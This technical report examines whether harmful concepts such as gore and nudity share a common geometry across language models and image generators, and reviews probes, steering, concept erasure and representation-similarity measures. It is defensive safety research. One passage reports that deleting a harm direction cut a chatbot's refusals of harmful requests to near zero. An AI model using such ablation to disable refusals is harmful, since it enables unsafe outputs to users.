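# Whether Harmful Concepts Are Represented Alike in Diffusion Transformers, Autoregressive Image Models and Language Models

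## Three kinds of generator and what the geometry of a concept means

Generative models are neural networks that produce text, images or other media in response to a prompt. These networks represent each word of the prompt and each patch of the image as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Inputs with similar meanings tend to have points close together, and the change from ordinary content to nudity, violence or hate often follows a roughly constant direction. The geometry of a concept is this arrangement of points and directions. Researchers use it to detect harmful content before it reaches the output and to steer a network away from producing it.

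Researchers do not yet know how similar the geometry of harmful concepts is across language models and the two main designs of image generator (diffusion transformers and autoregressive image models). If the geometry is the same, a detector or correction built for a chatbot could also protect an image generator. Otherwise, every new design needs its own safety tools and its own harmful examples to build them from.

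### One prompt in three generators

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) gives "a bloodied corpse lying on a city sidewalk at night" as an example of a violent prompt. A language model splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one, and the process repeats with that token added at the end. The output might be the next line of a crime novel or a refusal.

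A diffusion transformer generates an image using separate parts, as the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes for one current system. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Guided by those vectors, a transformer called the image backbone produces an image in compressed form, which a variational autoencoder (VAE) expands into pixels.

The backbone works by removing noise. In the scheme that *Draw and Tell* (2026) describes, training mixes a clean compressed image x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions:

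xₛ = (1 − s)·x₀ + s·ε, with s between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Generation follows that direction backwards in steps, from pure noise at s = 1 to a finished image at s = 0. In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the widely used model FLUX.1-dev in 28 steps. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each of the model's 57 blocks processes 512 prompt tokens and 1,024 image tokens in one sequence, so text and image tokens can attend to each other directly.

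The text encoder is often itself a language model. Qwen-Image takes its representation of the prompt from the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can also chat about text and pictures, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). Another generator, Z-Image-Turbo, uses the language model Qwen3. The FLUX models use T5-XXL, an older text model, together with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Finding a harmful concept in the text encoder may therefore reveal something about a language model without showing what the backbone that makes the picture contains.

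An autoregressive image model is closer to a language model in how it works. A tokeniser first converts images into discrete tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, and the model learns to predict them in order. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Safety Gap*, write the probability of an image of N tokens, given a prompt c, as a product:

p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | t₁, c) × … × p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁, c).

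The model fills in the night street patch by patch, usually row by row from the top. A newer variant predicts scale by scale. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) explains that this variant produces a very coarse map of the whole scene, then a finer one conditioned on the coarse one, and so on, predicting all the tokens of one scale in parallel.

Some systems use one network for both text and images. *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing institute BAAI, has a vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 visual tokens, and a single transformer predicts the next token of either kind. Such a model needs no separate text encoder. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sorts these unified models into autoregressive models, diffusion models that refine both text and images in several passes, and hybrids that write text token by token but make images by diffusion.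 OpenAI was early to sell a unified model. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in GPT-4o's architecture.

The categories overlap even among models that only make images. *G-STAR* (2026) lists GLM-Image, which predicts visual tokens autoregressively and then passes them to a diffusion decoder, and *RAE-AR* (2026) describes autoregressive models that predict continuous values instead of discrete tokens. A difference between one diffusion transformer and one autoregressive model could therefore come from the tokeniser, the text encoder or the training data as easily as from the method of generation.

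### Hidden states, directions and what one can do with them

Researchers compare hidden states. A hidden state is the vector a network holds for one token at a given layer, or the average of those vectors over tokens. In Emu3.5 it has 5,120 entries. Studies differ in which hidden state they use. Poppi and colleagues average over all the tokens of a prompt at the final layer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses only the last token, at an intermediate layer. In a diffusion transformer, researchers must also choose between text and image tokens and pick a denoising step, and in a scale-by-scale model they must pick a scale. No position in a language model has an obvious counterpart in either kind of model.

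A concept direction is the difference between two averages. Given N inputs aᵢ that contain the concept and M inputs bᵢ that lack it, with h(x) for the hidden state of input x,

v = (1/N) Σ h(aᵢ) − (1/M) Σ h(bᵢ).

Many researchers then rescale v to length 1. A safety direction is v with the sign reversed, so it points from unsafe content to matched safe content. Close matching matters because v also picks up whatever else differs on average between the two sets, such as length or tone. Poppi and colleagues pair the bloodied corpse with "a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night", so that the street, the hour and the pose largely cancel in the subtraction and the gore remains. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the safe rewrite changes as little as possible, and the researchers discard a pair if the safe version still contains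 unsafe content or alters the rest of the scene.

A probe detects the concept from the network's hidden states without changing the network. The simplest kind computes the score s(x) = h(x)·v, the extent to which the hidden state h(x) points along the direction v, and classifies the input as harmful when the score exceeds a threshold. Aziz and colleagues probed three language models in 23 languages, using a direction derived from ten widely used languages. In most of the 23, a random harmful prompt had a more than 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one.

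Steering changes the network's behaviour by adding the vector during generation, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. One can also delete the direction by subtracting from h its component along v. The distinction between reading and steering matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses, in which case steering along the same direction would do nothing. In the models that Aziz and colleagues studied, deleting the direction at the right layer cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two.

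Concept erasure alters a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A common method for diffusion models retrains the network until the noise it predicts for a prompt with the concept matches the noise that the original network predicts for a neutral prompt. Other methods edit the weights by formula or intervene during generation. When Zhong and colleagues applied the retraining method to a scale-by-scale model, matching predicted tokens instead of noise, image quality collapsed because each scale builds on the coarser ones and the errors accumulated. They got it to work by feeding the network tokens from the neutral prompt during training. The initial failure is evidence about how scale-by-scale models generate images, but it doesn't show whether they represent nudity differently from diffusion models.

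### Harm and refusal

Language models add a complication because developers train them to decline harmful requests. The tendency to decline varies along the refusal direction, which researchers often treated as the model's representation of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that harm and refusal have separate directions. They take the harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the end of the input, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

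Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". According to the LessWrong summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harm result is more convincing than the refusal result, because "No" is also a way of refusing, and steering towards refusal would favour that answer whether or not the model's assessment had changed.

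Other evidence also suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) found the two directions close together at middle depth in Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late layers. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in widely used languages to 43.9% in rarer ones such as Yoruba and Khmer, although the probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in the rarer languages. Their "harmfulness direction" probably reflects some refusal as well, since they chose the layer at which deleting it most reduced refusal. According to the LessWrong summary, harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Two chatbots could therefore represent refusal similarly, because their developers trained them towards similar behaviour, and still arrange their representations of violence and hate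 differently.

Many image generators represent harmful concepts but have no mechanism for refusing. In a standard diffusion transformer, the image tokens draw on the prompt tokens, but the network never predicts text, so it can't decline in words. Qwen2.5-VL can refuse a request when it runs as a chatbot, but inside Qwen-Image it supplies only hidden states. Commercial services handle refusal outside the image model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks by a language model before a request reaches the image model, and a separate monitor that screens the inputs and the finished picture. On test prompts designed to elicit sexual images from one of the system's two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, these safeguards blocked 89.1%, while 10.4% produced a safe image and 0.52% showed the user an unsafe one.

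Lee and colleagues observed the same division without looking inside the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused image requests only through the surrounding system, whereas most of GPT-5's refusals in text came from the model itself. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of their text-to-image prompts and 6.2% of their text-only prompts, though the two sets covered different harms. Most image backbones have no counterpart to a refusal direction, so a comparison across all three kinds of generator should focus on how they represent harm.

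### What "comparable geometry" can mean

Suppose one network's hidden states were a rotated and shifted copy of another's, so that h_B = R·h_A + b, where R is a rotation and b a fixed vector. The distances between inputs would be identical in the two networks. The concept directions would also correspond, since b cancels in the subtraction and v_B = R·v_A. Adding R·v_A to the second network would therefore be the same as adding its own direction. Every sense of "the same geometry" holds in this ideal case. Real networks approximate it at best, so one sense can hold when another fails.

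The weakest form of similarity is that the two networks have the same relations among inputs, so prompts that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. CKA, RSA and similar measures score this over a whole collection of inputs, without aligning the networks' coordinates. A high score is weak evidence that the networks represent harmful concepts alike. If gore accounts for a tiny part of the variation in a collection of captions, two networks can represent dogs, streets and weather alike, represent gore differently, and still get a nearly perfect score.

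A more specific claim about the concept itself is that a simple transformation, such as a rotation fitted on other inputs, maps one network's harm direction onto the other's. Even then, the mapped direction may not affect what the second network generates. Some researchers therefore test whether adding the mapped vector changes the image as the second network's own safety direction would, for example by removing a corpse from a sidewalk.

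Researchers test the output with automatic measures. Attack success rate is the share of generated images that detectors flag as unsafe. Poppi and colleagues count an image if either of two detectors flags it: NudeNet, which detects nudity, or Q16, which covers a wider range including violence. CLIP similarity measures how well an image matches its caption (higher is better). FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a reference set (lower is better). Studies use different detectors and reference sets, so their figures are hard to compare.

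The measures also have to be read together, because damaging a generator can lower its rate of unsafe images. When Poppi and colleagues steered Qwen-Image with a random vector, the attack success rate fell from 0.384 to 0.222 and CLIP similarity from 0.332 to 0.279. A lower rate of unsafe images is therefore weak evidence of shared geometry unless the carried vector reduces the rate clearly more than a random vector does, with a similar loss of quality.

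"Transfer" is an equally loose word. Often it means that researchers refit the same method to a new model, using that model's own harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues report that their safeguard for FLUX transfers to Qwen-Image, where it cut the number of sexual images to 38% of the original count. But the safeguard relies on a profile with one entry for each of FLUX's 1,368 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each block. A network with different heads needs a newly measured profile, so only the method transferred. This kind of success shows that both models have some usable trace of the concept, though the trace might look quite different in each.

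Mapping requires more similarity between models. Poppi and colleagues compute a safety direction in a language model, fit a map to the target's space on 27,000 harmless texts, and use the map to transfer the direction. They use no harmful examples from the target, so if the mapped direction works, and works better than a random vector, the correspondence between the two spaces must extend to harmful content, which the map was not fitted on.

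Copying a vector unchanged from one model to another is the most demanding kind of transfer and is rarely possible. The two models' hidden states must have the same length, and their coordinates must mean the same thing. There is no reason to expect matching coordinates when the models were trained from separate random starting points. Copying can work between closely related models. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors computed on instruction-tuned language models also worked in related base models.

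## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

Researchers first run the same n inputs, such as captions, through both models and record one hidden state per input from each. They stack one model's hidden states as the rows of a table X and the other's as the rows of a table Y, then subtract each column's mean. Row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same input, but the columns have no such correspondence. The models may also differ in width, the number of entries in a hidden state.

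CKA, RSA and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score compare how similar the inputs are to one another in each model's space, so the two spaces don't need to share coordinates. Procrustes and ridge regression fit a map from one space to the other, which a researcher can then use to transfer a harm direction.

### Comparing relations among inputs

RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because it is hard to know which channel of a brain recording corresponds to which unit of a computer model. For each system, one computes the distance between the hidden states (or brain responses) of every pair of inputs, which gives a list D of n(n − 1)/2 numbers. RSA is the correlation between the two lists, often after replacing each distance by its rank:

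RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y)).

With Euclidean distances, rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the score, and neither does any stretching that preserves the order of the distances. Many researchers instead use a distance based on correlation, and then a rotation can change the score, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) points out. The full set of distances shows which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down, according to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), but the score is a single correlation and loses that detail.

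Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. It uses dot products instead of distances. Let K = XXᵀ be the n × n table of dot products between hidden states in one model, and L = YYᵀ the same table for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L, treated as two long vectors:

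CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖·‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a space along one axis does not.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. On transformers, which are more relevant to this report, all the measures they tried did reasonably well.

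The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe the usual recipe. One rescales every hidden state to length 1, caps extreme values, and lists for each input i the k other inputs with the largest dot products. Writing N_X(i) and N_Y(i) for the two models' lists, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

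(1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score stays the same as long as the lists do, even if distant clusters of inputs move much further apart. It also depends heavily on the collection of inputs. Among 1,024 pictures with captions, the nearest neighbour of a car may be just another vehicle. Among a million, it may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged a collection in this way, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.717 to 0.888. With k fixed at 10, enlarging the collection therefore shifts the test from agreement on broad categories to agreement on fine detail.

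### Fitting a map

A Procrustes map is the rotation Q, with reflection allowed, that brings X as close as possible to Y:

minimise ‖Y − XQ‖² subject to QᵀQ = I.

The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites Peter Schönemann's 1966 paper on the problem. If the models differ in width, one can pad the narrower table with zeros. A harm direction v from X, written as a row, becomes vQ in the space of Y.

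The quality of the fit also gives a similarity score. If X and Y are first scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the squared distance between them after the fit is 2 − 2t, where t is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. I'll call t the Procrustes overlap. It is 1 for a perfect fit.

A rotation can't stretch anything, so a Procrustes map fits badly when one model gives harm much more room than the other does.

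Ridge regression allows stretching, squashing and mixing of coordinates, and the two widths may differ. It finds the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², which is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in Y that the map predicts from X. It is asymmetric because X may predict Y better than Y predicts X. *NinaXander* (2026), a project that joins language models from different families, uses the R² of a linear map at each layer alongside CKA.

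The penalty λ discourages large weights. Without it, a model whose width is at least the number of inputs can generally fit any target exactly, including noise. Kornblith and colleagues proved a related limit. If a measure is unaffected by every invertible linear change to a representation, it gives the same score to all representations with as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Researchers therefore need a penalty and should compute R² on inputs not used as anchors. But the penalty has a drawback for safety work, because it weakens low-variance directions most. It shrinks each direction of X by the factor σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² is the sum of squares along that direction.

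### A near-perfect score with no trace of harm

Suppose model X represents four prompts as the points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first coordinate is the topic, say 3 for streets and −3 for kitchens, and the second is harm, with 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. Model Y represents only the topic, so it places the same prompts at 3, 3, −3 and −3 and can't distinguish a corpse on a street from a man lying still on one.

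The column means are already zero. XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY is 36, and XᵀY has the entries 36 and 0. So

CKA = 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36) = 36 / 36.22 ≈ 0.994.

For RSA, the six distances in X are 2 for the two pairs with the same topic, 6 for the two pairs with the same harm, and √40 ≈ 6.32 for the two pairs that differ in both. In the same order, the distances in Y are 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Tied distances share their average rank, so the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5 for X and 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 for Y. The correlation between these ranks is 12/√(16 × 12) ≈ 0.87.

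| Measure | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.994 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.87 |
| Mutual nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.95 |
| R², predicting all of X from Y | 0.90 |
| R², predicting only the harm axis of X from Y | 0.00 |

The perfect neighbour score shows that this measure can mislead when safe and unsafe prompts are matched. In both models, each prompt's nearest neighbour is its match with the opposite harm label. The models therefore score well for placing matched prompts together, whether or not their representations separate safe from unsafe. Comparing the harm direction itself reveals the difference, since it is (0, 2) in X and Y has none.

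CKA can also be low even when two models share the harm axis. A model that kept only that axis would have a CKA of about 0.11 with X, although it would separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. A low global score therefore doesn't prove that a safety direction will fail to transfer.

CKA behaves like this because it weights each direction by the variance that direction explains, as Kornblith and colleagues show. If harm's variance is r times the topic's, deleting harm lowers CKA to 1/√(1 + r²), a loss of about r²/2. The Procrustes overlap falls to 1/√(1 + r), a loss of about r/2. Here r is 1/9. If r were 1/100, CKA would be 0.99995 and the Procrustes overlap 0.995. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves in general that CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes depends on the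 variance itself.

The same thing happens in a real network. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a text model, starting with those that account for the least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a probe for positive and negative sentiment had already dropped from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. Procrustes is therefore the safer choice for small concepts, but it can also fail to detect the loss of much usable information.

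A safety concept may account for even less of the variance than sentiment does. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that global scores don't identify which features two models share.

### Similarity by chance

Unrelated models can also get high scores. In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so a table of dot products between random hidden states has large entries on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and comparatively small ones elsewhere. Two models that output pure noise therefore have almost the same table, which gives them a high raw CKA score.

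For independent noise that varies equally in all directions, a formula that Murphy and colleagues give for the expected score reduces to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

when both models have width d. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, noise scores about 0.80. Bringing that below 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. The floor is lower when a few directions carry most of the variance, as they often do in trained networks, so researchers have to measure it. *TextNCA* (2026) gives a floor of about 0.20 for random pairs on 2,048 tokens of text. One of that model's early states scores at most 0.26 against most later ones, which is barely above chance.

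Width also inflates the scores of related models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that, with a fixed number of inputs, the raw CKA between two noisy copies of one signal approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak their true similarity. Scores can therefore rise from small models to large ones even if the large models are no more alike.

Unrelated models get a much lower neighbour score. Each of their lists is a random choice of k from the n − 1 other inputs, so two lists share k × k/(n − 1) inputs on average. Dividing by k gives an expected score of k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is just under 0.01, whatever the width.

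Searching for the best layer adds another bias. Researchers rarely know which layers should correspond, so many compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. A language model with 32 layers and FLUX.1-dev with its 57 blocks give 1,824 pairs. If the scores that arise by chance were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would lie, on average, about 3.3 standard deviations above their mean. Searching all 28 denoising steps as well would give 51,072 pairs and raise that figure to about 4.1. Neighbouring layers and steps resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it does not vanish. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of pure noise, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

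*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) avoids the search by combining the similarity tables of several layers in each network into one table, then comparing the two combined tables. This gives a single score for two whole networks.

### Correcting for chance

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal entries that inflate the raw score. One computes K and L as before, replaces their diagonals with zeros, and adds up each row to get the row sums kᵢ and lᵢ. The next step is to calculate

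H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The extra terms subtract the means without restoring the diagonal. The debiased score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). It is close to zero for unrelated models and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues showed the difference between raw and debiased CKA by comparing brain scans of people looking at 720 images with an image classifier's representations of the same images. When they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the classifier's images, raw CKA hardly fell. Debiased CKA was positive for correctly matched scans from early visual areas and about zero for shuffled ones.

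Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA, or of the squared Procrustes distance, can be entirely unbiased. They recommend a related distance that has an unbiased estimator but lacks CKA's normalisation, so it changes when a model's hidden states are rescaled. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual bias correction accounts for a limited sample of inputs but not of neurons. This matters most in brain research, because anyone with access to an artificial network can record its whole hidden state.

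Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any similarity score. For a single pair of layers, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the observed score s and choose a significance level, usually 0.05.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's hidden state in X is paired with a random input's hidden state in Y, and recompute the score. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort the observed score together with the 200 shuffled ones. The threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 values from the bottom, since 0.95 × 201 rounds up to 191.
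4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1 and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
5. Report the calibrated score, which is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If the raw score were 0.85 and the threshold 0.81, the calibrated score would be 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21.

A best-layer search has to be repeated in full after each shuffle. The same shuffle applies to every layer of Y, and the highest score across all the recomputed layer pairs is kept. The observed maximum is then compared with the 200 shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best score still inflates the result, because it does not correct for selecting the highest of many scores. The full procedure, applied to published evidence that models converge, removes most of the trend in global scores but leaves the trend in neighbour overlap.

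Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point found this way doesn't remove the bias from sampling a limited set of inputs or neurons. The p-value is still a valid test of whether the two representations are related at all.

Neither correction solves the four-prompt problem. Debiased CKA for X and Y is 0.995, slightly higher than the raw score. A full shuffle would also give a highly significant result in a larger collection built the same way, because the models share the topic axis.

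A narrower shuffle would help. Gröger and colleagues note that when inputs come in groups, the shuffle must preserve the grouping, for example by permuting only within each group. With matched prompts, one could pick a random half of the scenes and swap each one's safe and unsafe versions in Y, which leaves the topics in place. In the example, Y puts both versions at the same point, so the swaps change nothing. Every shuffled score then equals the observed one, and the calibrated score is correctly zero.

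### Choosing the hidden states and the inputs

All these scores depend on which hidden states go into X and Y. Studies of language models differ in which tokens they use. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) uses only the last token. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) gives every token its own row, which works when both tables come from the same text split in the same way. Models with different tokenisers split the same caption differently, so researchers usually reduce each caption to one vector. Averaging over tokens can dilute the effect of a single word such as "bloodied", while the hidden state at the last token of a chatbot's input may reflect an upcoming refusal more than the harm itself.

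In a diffusion transformer, averaging the representations over the prompt tokens may mostly recover what the text encoder supplied. Averaging over the image tokens better reflects the picture, but the result varies with the random starting noise. Using the same starting noise for every prompt, or averaging over many noise samples, reduces this variation.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. In the language model used in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), CKA was 0.842 between layers 24 and 32 but only 0.038 between layers 16 and 17. Comparing an image generator with layer 16 could therefore lead to a very different conclusion than comparing it with layer 17.

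Comparing diffusion models also requires choosing which denoising steps to measure. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by diffusion, computes CKA at selected steps and averages the results. For harmful images, an average could hide a concept that is clear only during part of the process. The image tokens contain only noise at the start, and the overall scene is largely settled by the end. Reporting each step separately avoids hiding such a concept, provided that the calibration accounts for any search for the best step.

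Finally, researchers must choose corresponding inputs for the models. They can give a caption to the language model and the matching picture to the image model, as Gröger and colleagues did with 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia. The picture contains details that the caption omits, and the result depends on how captions and pictures are paired. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour scores fell when they allowed several valid captions per image. A diffusion transformer can take the picture after it is compressed and mixed with noise, and an autoregressive image model can take it as a sequence of visual tokens.

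The alternative is to give both models the same caption. This matches how people use image generators, but the backbone receives the caption only as vectors from a text encoder. In Qwen-Image, that encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, so a high similarity score between the backbone and Qwen2.5-VL could reflect the vectors passed between them. Comparing the backbone with an unrelated language model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the text encoder's representations may resemble that model's.

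## The case that models converge on one shared geometry

The main reason to expect a safety direction to carry over from a chatbot to an image generator is the hypothesis that neural networks are converging on one representation of the world as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for networks with different designs, goals and training data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. Pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same events, so a network that models either well enough should recover the same relations among those events.

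### Why better models might converge

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks than for one that does only a few. A larger network can get closer to the best available representation, whatever its architecture. Training also favours simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complicated ways of fitting the same data.

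They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one caption, neither of which loses any information. A network f learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such network satisfies

f(x_a)·f(x_b) = log [P(x_a, x_b) / (P(x_a)·P(x_b))] + c,

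where P(x_a, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur close together and c is a constant. These probabilities depend only on the events, so they are the same for pictures and for captions. A picture network and a caption network therefore end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Two sets of vectors with the same table can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is the ideal case in which every concept direction carries over.

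Real captions leave out most of the picture. A news caption may mention an attack without describing the wounds in the photograph. Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can become. In their experiments, more detailed captions increased the similarity between language and vision models' representations.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a related theorem for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another view. Encoders for text, images or anything else agree up to a rotation if their training treats the same states of the world as matching pairs. The theorem assumes a finite world and unlimited data. It offers little evidence that chatbots converge, because the same paper shows that next-token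 prediction resembles training on badly chosen pairs. Such training makes an encoder use some dimensions for features specific to its own modality, which no rotation can align. A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), disputes a proof of this kind.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain convergence differently. They model a representation as a sum of directions for the few attributes an object has, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but their directions and strengths vary. When they compared language models with text-embedding models, they found more similarity for common words than for rare ones, roughly as if the noise shrank with the square root of a word's frequency. On this account, if a developer makes gore rare in an image generator's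 training data by filtering it out, the generator should represent gore less like a language model does.

The original evidence for convergence is modest. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models, and computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 10, keeping the best result over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. At that score, a picture and its caption share on average fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Without a search over layers, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, and later re-analyses narrowed the claim further.

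### Lining up two spaces by their shape alone

If two models' spaces have the same shape, we should be able to line them up without any input that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage. They call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, although they restrict it to networks with the same training objective and modality.

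Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, starts with embeddings of a million passages from model A and a million different passages from model B. It trains a translator to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real model B embeddings. The translator must also preserve the dot products between passages' embeddings, and translating a vector to model B's space and back must return roughly the original. To test the method, they translated embeddings of new passages and found the nearest of 8,192 real model B embeddings to each. When they translated from IBM's Granite to GTR, which has a different architecture, the nearest embedding belonged to the right passage 99% of the time, compared with 0% without translation.

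*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) matched or exceeded these results with a linear map that is close to a pure rotation. The method clusters each model's embeddings, pairs clusters across models by comparing how similar each one is to the others in its own model, then fits a Procrustes map and refines it. It needs 60,000 embeddings instead of two million and runs on an ordinary processor, which suggests that the text spaces differ mainly by a rotation.

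The vec2vec translators did much worse on specialised text. In the worst cases, such as translating from GTR to another text model, E5, the translator found the right passage 84% of the time on text like its training data but only 1% of the time on medical records. Yet the average cosine similarity to the right embedding was almost the same (0.83 and 0.82). The translator evidently put medical records in the right region but lost most of the differences among them. This is a warning for safety work, because an unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite also lie close together, and a translator can lose the distinction between them even when its average similarity is high.

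Translation to and from CLIP was also weaker, with success rates from 0% to 72%. CLIP was trained on images as well as text, but it processed only text in this test. The result is therefore relevant to image generators that use CLIP as a text encoder, but it does not show what their backbones contain.

### Comparing the effects of a change

Two models could represent inputs with similar geometry but use that geometry differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) therefore compares how changes to hidden states affect the output, which is what matters for steering.

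They use a technique called the Jacobian lens. Suppose one adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position p. The final layer's hidden state at a later position p′ then changes by approximately the Jacobian ∂h_L(p′)/∂h_ℓ(p), a matrix of derivatives, multiplied by δ. Averaging over many texts and positions gives one matrix for the layer:

J = average over texts and p of Σ ∂h_L(p′)/∂h_ℓ(p), with the sum over p′ ≥ p.

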